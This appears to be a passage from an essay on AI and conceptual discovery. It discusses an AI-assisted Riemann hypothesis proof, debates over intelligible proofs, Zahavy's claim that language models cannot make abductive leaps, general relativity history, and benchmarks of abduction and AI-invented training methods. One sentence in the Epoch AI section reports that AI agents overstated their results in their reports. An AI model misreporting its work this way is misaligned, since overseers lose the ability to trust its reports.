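The Riemann code may also contain new concepts that people haven't recognised, as the work of machines has before. Melvin's design contained the trick behind path identity before Krenn understood it, and Holden found the rule behind FunSearch's cap set almost three years after the program produced it. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that the proof may be mathematics' equivalent of Move 37. But Go players could see that move at once and only had to work out why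 it was good, while people studying the proof must first find the important steps among millions of lines of code.

Counting which definitions the code uses most wouldn't be enough to find new concepts. Library learning finds useful pieces of a program this way, but in a proof about numbers the most common pieces would include addition and other familiar ideas. The likeliest candidate so far is a substitute for multiplicity that Alpöge describes, made from a chain of theta lifts. It can be stated in a sentence, and it does for whole numbers something mathematicians could previously do only for polynomials.

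In *After Math*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede (2026) argue that an AI proof is incomplete until people understand it. They distinguish logical proofs, which are valid deductions that a machine can check, from intelligible proofs, which let mathematicians grasp why a statement is true, explain it to others and use the ideas elsewhere. The two used to go together, because nobody could write a very complicated deduction without first having the ideas, but AI has separated them. They therefore say that AI has given mathematics answers but not solutions. They add that even intelligible AI proofs wouldn't complete the work of mathematicians, who also develop concepts, ask new questions and connect distant areas.

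They accept that the opposite failure, a proof that people can read but not rely on, is just as bad. A draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis soon provided an example. On the same day as Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted the 940-page draft, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Within about eight hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it.

De Toffoli and Duede apply their view to Alpöge's result in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, stressing that a proof should let mathematicians check a claim for themselves instead of taking somebody's word for it. This is a good account of what mathematicians want from a proof, but "empty" goes too far. Yates points out that hundreds of existing theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, and all of their conclusions now hold. The quasi-Riemann proof also shows that people can understand an AI proof quite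 quickly, and it would be odd to say that it became a proof only when they did.

Tao makes a similar distinction without denying that the results are proofs. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, based on his lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, describes five stages in solving a problem:

1. Somebody finds a proof.
2. People or machines verify it.
3. Somebody explains it clearly.
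4. Other mathematicians digest and accept it.
5. The result enters the standard theory of its field in its most natural form.

Solving famous problems used to be a fair measure of progress because the later stages usually followed. It stops being a good measure once AI companies aim directly at the first stage. Tao expects an "era of proof abundance", in which proofs are produced faster than people can absorb them. He also thinks AI-written explanations can be too smooth. Readers can see where the difficulty is from a human author's apologetic remark or unusually careful lemma, but a polished text may hide it. In a separate post, Tao (2026) warned that an AI solution could spoil a problem as a source of further advances.

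Tao's last stage matters most for the question of new concepts. He points out that AI systems learned mathematics from theories that people had spent centuries reworking into their best form. These theories are the ingredients combined in the 2026 proofs. If nobody turns the new proofs into theory, the stock of ingredients will hardly grow, however many problems AI solves. Tao thinks AI tools can do least to speed up this stage. That may be too pessimistic, since Claude helped to shorten the Riemann proof by a factor of more than 200 in five days, although shortening a proof is not the same as finding its natural form.

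Alpöge expects much simpler versions of the argument and thinks the method will extend to an even broader class of functions. If mathematicians can isolate the idea of multiplicity for whole numbers and use it on a different problem, the idea will have the short statement and wider use that Gangloff requires of a concept. Claude would then deserve part of the credit for proposing the chain of √X lifts, and so would Alpöge, who was looking for something to play the role of multiplicity in the first place.

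## Inventing general relativity or a new training method

The Riemann hypothesis was 167 years old when Alpöge and Claude proved it, so they knew what they had to prove. Albert Einstein had no such statement when he began work on general relativity in 1907. Nobody had asked for a theory in which gravity is the curvature of space and time, or could have described one well enough to search for it. If optimisation can't produce anything new, it should fail at inventions like this. Some researchers have asked whether a machine could have invented general relativity, and others have tested whether current models can invent new machine learning methods.

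### Deduction, induction and abduction

Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that language models could not have done what Einstein did. Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, starts from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who distinguished three kinds of inference. Peirce's own example was a bag of beans:

- **Deduction.** All the beans in this bag are white, and these beans are from this bag. Therefore these beans are white.
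- **Induction.** These beans are from this bag, and these beans are white. Therefore all the beans in this bag are probably white.
- **Abduction.** All the beans in this bag are white, and the beans on the table are white. Therefore the beans on the table probably came from this bag.

Zahavy compares deduction to running a program to see what it outputs, and induction to writing a program that passes a set of tests. He thinks that AI has mastered induction and will soon master deduction, but that it has no mechanism for abduction.

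Abduction looks easy in the bean example because the bag is already in the room. A doctor who matches symptoms to a known disease does much the same thing. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Zahavy accepts that language models can do this too, but he is concerned with the harder task of inventing an explanation that nobody has yet put into words. In a letter to his friend Maurice Solovine, Einstein drew this step as a jump from experience up to a set of axioms, from which deduction leads back down to predictions.

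### Mercury and the missing planet

When Einstein began working on general relativity, Newton's theory of gravity agreed with almost every measurement. The exception was Mercury's orbit, an ellipse that slowly turns. The pull of the other planets explains all but about 43 arcseconds of the turning per century, a discrepancy that takes more than 8,000 years to add up to one degree. Urbain Le Verrier attributed it to an undiscovered planet near the Sun, which astronomers called Vulcan. This was a sensible guess, because he had already predicted Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus.

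Zahavy points out that Newton's theory fit the data of the time with hardly any error, so nothing would have led a program fitting that data to replace it. The program would have patched the theory, as astronomers did when they proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan. Adding Vulcan takes seven extra numbers, one for its mass and six for its orbit.

An even simpler patch was to change the power in Newton's law, which says that gravity weakens with the square of the distance. If the power is 2 + δ instead of 2, an orbit turns by about πδ radians each time round. Mercury's unexplained turning is 5 × 10⁻⁷ radians per orbit, so δ must be about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷. The American astronomer Asaph Hall proposed this in 1894, with a power of 2.00000016, but the Moon's orbit later ruled it out. One would expect this patch from an optimiser that can adjust the numbers in a theory but not its form.

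General relativity gets the same 43 arcseconds without adjusting anything. It predicts that an orbit turns by

6πGM/(c²a(1 − e²))

radians each time round. For the Sun, GM/c² is 1.48 km. Mercury's average distance, a, is 57.9 million km, and e, which measures how stretched the orbit is, is 0.206. The result is 5 × 10⁻⁷ radians, or about a tenth of an arcsecond, and Mercury goes round 415 times a century.

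Zahavy argues that an objective penalising arbitrary numbers as well as errors would not have guided a search to Einstein's theory, because the theory's simplicity was visible only at the end. Einstein's 1913 draft replaced Newton's single equation with ten complicated ones that had no clear geometric meaning, and it still got Mercury's orbit wrong. A search that kept only improvements would have discarded it. Lehman and Stanley's robots had the same problem in the deceptive maze. Zahavy's argument is strong against plain hill-climbing but weaker against methods such as novelty search and the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keep some low-scoring candidates.

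### The falling observer

Zahavy is more optimistic about deduction, and thinks a modern language model could plausibly derive general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions. It might even have saved Einstein two years. In 1913 his friend Marcel Grossmann came very close to the right equations, but the two of them rejected these because they wrongly believed that the equations didn't reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak. Zahavy thinks the difficulty is in coming up with the assumptions.

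The most important idea behind general relativity, the equivalence principle, came from what Einstein called the happiest thought of his life. A person falling from a roof feels no gravity, because everything nearby falls at the same rate. Conversely, in a closed box accelerating through empty space, released objects hit the floor together, just as they would on Earth, and no experiment inside the box can distinguish the acceleration from gravity. Einstein concluded that the two are equivalent, at least over small distances.

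Zahavy says that Einstein reached general relativity by imagining a physical sensation. Language models have read about falling but have never felt it, so he thinks they can't take the same step. He proposes giving them "world models", programs that simulate a physical environment. He doesn't think video generators are enough, since they show an apple falling only because apples usually fall in videos. He prefers systems like DeepMind's Genie, which generates a world that an agent can act in. To repeat Einstein's thought experiment, the agent would have to cut the elevator's cable and see what happens. Zahavy limits his proposal to the physical sciences, so the Riemann proof is not a counterexample.

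But it takes only a little algebra to make gravity disappear. Let m be a body's inertial mass, which measures how hard it is to push, and w its gravitational mass, which measures how strongly gravity pulls it. If x is its height and x″ its acceleration, Newton's theory says that

m·x″ = −w·g.

An observer who started falling at time zero measures heights from a moving point, so the body's height for this observer is y = x + ½gt². Its acceleration is then x″ + g, and

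m·y″ = (m − w)·g.

If the two masses are equal, the right-hand side is zero and every body moves as though there were no gravity. Experiments had shown that the masses are equal to within about one part in a billion.

Newton had proved a version of this result in 1687. For more than two hundred years, physicists had bodies and knew the fact, but they lacked a reason to take it seriously and didn't see what it suggested about gravity. It is therefore hard to see why a machine would draw Einstein's conclusion from watching objects float in a simulated elevator.

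Newton's theory doesn't explain why inertial and gravitational mass are equal, which is one possible reason to investigate gravity even though Newton's predictions were almost perfect. Lenat's program AM gave priority to unlikely coincidences, and a program with a similar rule would have had grounds to investigate this one. So a search can still have something to guide it when prediction error is small, depending on what its objective measures.

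### Abduction without a body

Farmer (2026) replies more generally in *Abduction Without a Body?* that although physical experience can lead to a new hypothesis, not every hypothesis requires it. Rewriting a problem can also reveal a hidden pattern, as the change of coordinates does above.

Farmer focuses on what he calls identity abduction, the guess that two things from different fields are the same. His evidence is a single episode in which someone showed an AI model a figure from research on gravitational memory, the lasting displacement that a gravitational wave leaves behind. The model suggested that the mathematics in the figure was equivalent to a method astronomers use to map mass from distorted images of galaxies, and then verified this. The two fields use different words, but both draw short lines without arrowheads. These lines look the same after half a turn, as does the kind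 of quantity both fields study.

Farmer says that one real case is enough to refute the claim that it can never happen but doesn't show how often it does, and he proposes measuring that with a benchmark that uses blinded runs and decoys. The episode also joins two theories that people had already written down. That is less than Einstein did, although the equivalence principle is itself a claim that two apparently different things are the same.

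### Conflicts between theories

Einstein was also dissatisfied with Newton's theory because in it gravity acts instantly across any distance. In James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, influences travel through fields at the speed of light, and special relativity doesn't allow any influence to travel faster than that. Zahavy agrees that an AI system could find this contradiction by reading the literature, much as a programmer finds a bug, but he says that finding a bug is not the same as fixing it.

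Max Planck's work on heat radiation is a useful comparison. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) describes how classical physics implied that a hot object should give off an infinite amount of energy, most of it at high frequencies. Neither this problem nor Planck's solution depends on what heat feels like. In 1900 he assumed that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in units of size E = hν, where ν is the frequency and h is a new constant. At high frequencies a single unit requires more energy than the object can usually supply, so the infinity disappears.

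Balani and Panda understate the evidence Planck had. New measurements reached him in October 1900. He found a formula that fitted them, and some weeks later he worked out the assumption behind it. His discovery therefore mixed induction and abduction, which is probably common.

They also offer their own explanation for why language models can't jump. Planck had to resolve the contradiction, whereas keeping a false rule has no physical consequences for a model with fixed parameters. This may be true of a single answer from a chatbot, but it isn't true of a search. FunSearch, for example, deletes weak programs, and that consequence shapes the result even though it isn't physical.

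Another reply to Zahavy, which Balani and Panda attribute to Zheng-Xin, is that Einstein's route to general relativity wasn't the only one. The physicist Richard Feynman later reached the same equations without Einstein's elevator thought experiment. He assumed that a massless particle carries gravity, as the photon carries light, and worked out what kind of theory would be consistent. But Feynman used quantum field theory, which nobody had in 1907, so although his work shows that the equations can be reached in more than one way, it doesn't show that a machine could have found his route at the time.

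A better historical test is how other people tried to resolve the same contradiction. In 1912 and 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström reconciled gravity with special relativity in a simpler theory than Einstein's. It predicts that gravity doesn't bend light and that Mercury's orbit turns slightly in the wrong direction.

Zahavy is therefore right that a contradiction doesn't determine its own solution. Still, it guided both men's search and ruled out most of what they might have tried. The 43-arcsecond discrepancy in Mercury's orbit had been too small to make anyone give up Newton's theory, but it was then enough to choose between the candidates. This is the generate-and-test loop again, with the contradiction guiding the generator and old data serving as the test.

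### A model that stops at 1911

The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has suggested training an AI system only on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it can come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis would consider a system that succeeded to be artificial general intelligence.

A test of Zahavy's claim needs a training cut-off before the end of 1907, the year Einstein published the equivalence principle. In 1911 he used the principle to predict that the Sun bends starlight, though by only half the correct amount. A model trained on everything up to 1911 could therefore read about the principle. It would still have to think of curved spacetime, as Einstein did in 1912, and find the right equations. That would be a remarkable achievement, but Zahavy could say that the model had started after the jump.

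Some models of roughly this kind exist. In late 2025 a team that included the economic historian Hans-Joachim Voth of the University of Zurich described Ranke-4B, a family of models trained from scratch on old texts, with cut-off dates from 1913 onwards. The team wanted to let historians question a model that had no information about later events, not to make discoveries. Each model was trained on about 80 billion tokens. Qwen3, the modern family whose design they borrow, was trained on about 36 trillion, 450 times as many. Nobody has reported a historical model that derived general relativity, but if a model with so little training text and only four billion parameters failed to do so, we would learn very little about whether machines can produce new concepts.

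A basic difficulty with the test is that the models good enough to have a chance learned their skills from modern text, and there may not be enough writing from before 1911 to teach the same skills. A model could practise reasoning on artificial problems instead, but whoever wrote those problems would know about relativity.

Cut-off dates are also hard to enforce. A scanned book from 1890 may have an introduction from 1960, and a catalogue may list the wrong year. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) rates tests with a cut-off date above ordinary rediscovery for this purpose, but warns that later knowledge can still get in indirectly. Experimenters can also give away the most important part of the answer, for example by asking the model whether gravity might be a kind of geometry.

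### Finding the changed rule

Smaller tests of abduction are easier to control. *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire* (Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann, 2026) introduces one called Elenchos. It starts from a formal system such as the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language in which everything is a function. The test may secretly change one or more of the system's rules, and a model has to work out which rules, if any, have changed.

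Arithmetic can illustrate the task. Suppose a calculator gives 20 for 2 + 3 × 4, instead of the usual 14. It could now be working from left to right, or doing every addition before any multiplication, since both rules give 20. Trying 2 × 3 + 4 separates them, because the first rule gives 10 and the second gives 14.

Steiglechner and colleagues found that models often noticed that a system had changed but had trouble identifying the rule responsible. They did much worse when several changes interacted, and frequently found only some of them. Giving the models more time to reason helped only modestly, though the researchers call this result preliminary. Astronomers who believed in Vulcan had similar trouble, measuring the discrepancy correctly but misidentifying its cause.

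*AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on a wider range of tasks, with 27 sets of problems including medical diagnosis, detective stories and computer faults. In one set, e-CARE, the task is to explain an everyday event. When choosing from a list, the models picked exactly the correct explanations 75% of the time on average. When they wrote their own explanation, another model accepted it 47% of the time. Part of the gap may come from the marking, because the judge compared each explanation with a single reference answer and could reject a good explanation that differed from it.

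In another task, evidence about a cyberattack arrived in four to six instalments, and the model named the likely attacker after each one. The models rarely changed their first guess. This is a worrying habit for a scientist, though humans have it too. The result is weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026, because most of the eight models were small or cheap, and Salimi and colleagues turned off the models' built-in reasoning for this task wherever they could.

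A third test produced nearly the opposite result. Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026), in *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*, wanted to know whether a model can drop the obvious answer and invent the right one. Their simplest puzzle has three boxes in a row. The first and last hold one item each, and the model has to fill in the middle one. Without further information, the natural answer is that it holds one item too. Then come the constraints:

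1. An operation rearranges the items in the middle box, and doing it twice puts everything back.
2. The operation doesn't move the item that corresponds to the one in the first box.
3. The operation moves something.
4. The box holds at most three items.

One item must stay in place and at least two others must swap, so the box must hold exactly three items. Two of them do not appear in the data.

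On longer chains of this kind, three of the strongest models gave the obvious answer in 106 of 108 trials without the constraints and the correct answer in 159 of 162 trials with them. Across all 14 models and every version of the test, the models gave the obvious answer once in 13,300 constrained replies. Models can therefore postulate things that aren't in the data when the rules require it. But Shi and colleagues supplied the rules and the form of the answer, and they say that Einstein's jump also involved proposing those.

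Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, deny that any of this is abduction. They argue that a model's hypotheses only look like abduction because the model learned from texts in which people had reasoned that way. Elenchos gives this view some support, since the models struggled with freshly altered formal systems, which are unlikely to be in anybody's writings. The models' explanations of the boxes are evidence against it, because the boxes are also unlikely to have been written about. If a model can regularly explain situations that nobody has written about, it is not clear what it would mean to say that it isn't really explaining them.

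### Can AI invent a training method?

Machine learning is a convenient field for testing invention because researchers can run a new method within hours and measure how well it works. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes such a test by the research group Epoch AI. AI agents had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published, without ever having seen it.

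The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model that writes a faulty program may learn only that the whole attempt failed. In SDPO, the model processes its attempt again together with feedback, such as an error message, which changes the probability it gives to each word it might have written. Training then moves the predictions it makes without the feedback towards those it makes with it, so the model learns which parts of the attempt to change.

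The agents didn't have to reinvent SDPO. Any method would do if it improved results by as much. This is a sensible way to set the task, because it fixes the objective and leaves the form of the answer almost entirely open. (Gangloff could still say that the candidate type, a training method, was fixed.)

The agents ran experiments costing thousands of dollars in computing time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the gain from SDPO, the human method, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. If SDPO had raised a score from 50 to 60, the agents' methods would have raised it to 51.5 and 50.2. In their reports, the agents made their results sound better than they were.

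Two newer models did better, though they didn't fully match SDPO either. But SDPO was already in their training data, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement was invention. Any test of this design will soon have the same problem, because the human method must be too recent to be in the models' training data, and within months it will be in the training data of their successors. Epoch AI can switch to a newer paper, but its method may be easier or harder to match, which makes it difficult to compare this year's models with next year's.

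The standard was also very high. People publish thousands of machine learning papers every year, and Epoch AI picked one whose method worked well. Most researchers with the same budget and a few days would probably have failed too. The result is good evidence that in October 2026 an agent couldn't produce a strong new method on demand, but it doesn't show that agents invent less than a typical researcher does.

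### Ideas on paper and ideas in practice

Models look much more inventive when nobody has to test their ideas by experiment. *AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to turn the abstracts of 1,214 papers from a leading machine learning conference into problem statements that didn't reveal the solutions. Other models then proposed solutions without looking anything up, and revised them in response to criticism. The best model, GPT-OSS-120B, succeeded on 70% to 79% of the problems, depending on the set-up, while two others succeeded on 31% to 51%. GPT-OSS-120B's proposals matched the published solution at most 19% of the time.

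Mishra and colleagues conclude that the models were solving problems and not just remembering answers. The low rate of matches suggests that the models weren't reciting the papers, but a bad proposal wouldn't match the published one either, so the conclusion depends on what counts as success. A proposal succeeded if a language model gave it at least four out of five both for being feasible and for solving the problem, and nobody tried any of the proposals out.

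Twenty researchers also compared models' proposals with published solutions to newer problems, without knowing which was which. Leaving out ties, they thought the model's proposal solved the problem better 73.5% of the time and was more original 65.2% of the time. Their agreement was only 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Unlike the models' proposals, the published solutions had been shown to work, but the researchers couldn't see this when comparing them.

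The failures are more informative. One problem was how to speed up AI agents that carry out steps one after another. The published solution borrowed a technique from computer processors, which predict the next instruction and start on it early. Both models suggested more routine improvements, such as saving results for reuse. Mishra and colleagues found that the models did well with familiar methods but missed analogies from other fields, and they propose leaving those to people. That advice no longer fits mathematics, where the best AI proofs of 2026 depended on connections between distant areas. The study tested much weaker models from 2025.

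Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford have studied what happens when people do carry out the ideas. In their first experiment, more than a hundred researchers in language processing wrote or reviewed research ideas. As Mishra and colleagues summarise it, reviewers rated a language model's ideas as more novel than the experts' and slightly less feasible. In a follow-up in 2025, 43 researchers each received an idea at random, from a person or a model, and spent more than 100 hours carrying it out. Other experts reviewed the resulting papers without knowing where the ideas had come from. The scores of the model's ideas fell significantly more than those of the human ideas, so the model's ideas no longer scored higher.

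This is what one would expect if it is easy to propose ideas that seem new. An idea can seem new because nobody has tried it, and sometimes nobody has tried it because it doesn't work. Experts have usually judged their ideas against years of failed experiments, most of which are never published, so a model can't learn from them. Reviewers of a proposal have to imagine the results, so they can easily miss a flaw that a hundred hours of work would reveal.

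### How can anyone tell that an idea is new?

An idea that works may still not be new. People had already come up with both the refactorable numbers that Colton's program found and Melvin's optical trick. Neither program had been given the earlier work, but a language model may have been trained on text that contains its idea, and developers rarely let outsiders check the training data.

In *The Refutability Gap*, Mossel (2026) regards this as a reason to doubt many claims of AI discovery. The training data are mostly private, and the public has no tools for searching them. Even with such tools, a search might miss the source, because the idea could appear in the data in another language or in different mathematical terms. A proof about graphs, for example, may have first appeared as a proof about quantum experiments.

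Mossel has three further complaints about how companies report discoveries. They keep updating their models, so nobody can repeat the experiment. They usually don't publish the full conversation with the model, which may contain hints from the scientists. And they tend to leave out the failures. If a model has a one in 200 chance of solving any given problem and a team tries it on 1,000 problems, it will solve about five. A reader who hears only about those five will greatly overestimate the model's ability. Anthropic's account of its work on the zeta function was better on this point, since it mentioned the 650 ideas that failed.

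Mossel counts a discovery as scientifically valid only if it comes with the training code, the model, a searchable copy of the training data and a complete record of the conversation. No leading company publishes all of these, so the standard would exclude nearly every result from the strongest models. It would be very useful for settling who deserves credit, but it makes less sense as a test of validity, because whether a proof is correct or a protein binds doesn't depend on what was in the model's training data.

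Anyone who finds an earlier source refutes a claim of novelty, as happened to Colton. Mossel therefore goes too far in also saying that such claims break the philosopher Karl Popper's rule that a scientific statement must be open to refutation. Private training data make an earlier source harder to find, but not impossible. Nobody can search everything that a human scientist has read and half forgotten either, which was Turing's point about original work in 1950. The difference is one of degree, but it is large, since a model is trained on more text than any person could read in thousands of lifetimes.

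Automated research systems try to deal with the problem by checking their ideas against published papers. Often they search for similar work and use a language model to decide whether any of it is too close. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) argues against checking a proposal as a whole, since even experts often disagree about whether one is novel. Its alternative, ClaimNov, splits a proposal into separate claims and checks each of them. For instance, a proposal might apply a known training method to a new kind of data and add a new way of measuring the result. ClaimNov can then mark the method as old and the measurement as new instead of averaging the two.

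The most convincing evidence comes from unsolved problems. A model can't have memorised a proof that didn't exist, so solving a long-open problem like the Riemann hypothesis would remove most of the doubt, though the model may still have read the decisive idea in another context. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* recommends recording the question, the available information, the system and the human contributions before anyone knows the answer, and then having outsiders check the result. But this method requires someone to write down the question first. It would have worked for Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had already measured and failed to explain, but not for the equivalence principle, because before 1907 nobody knew there was a question to ask.
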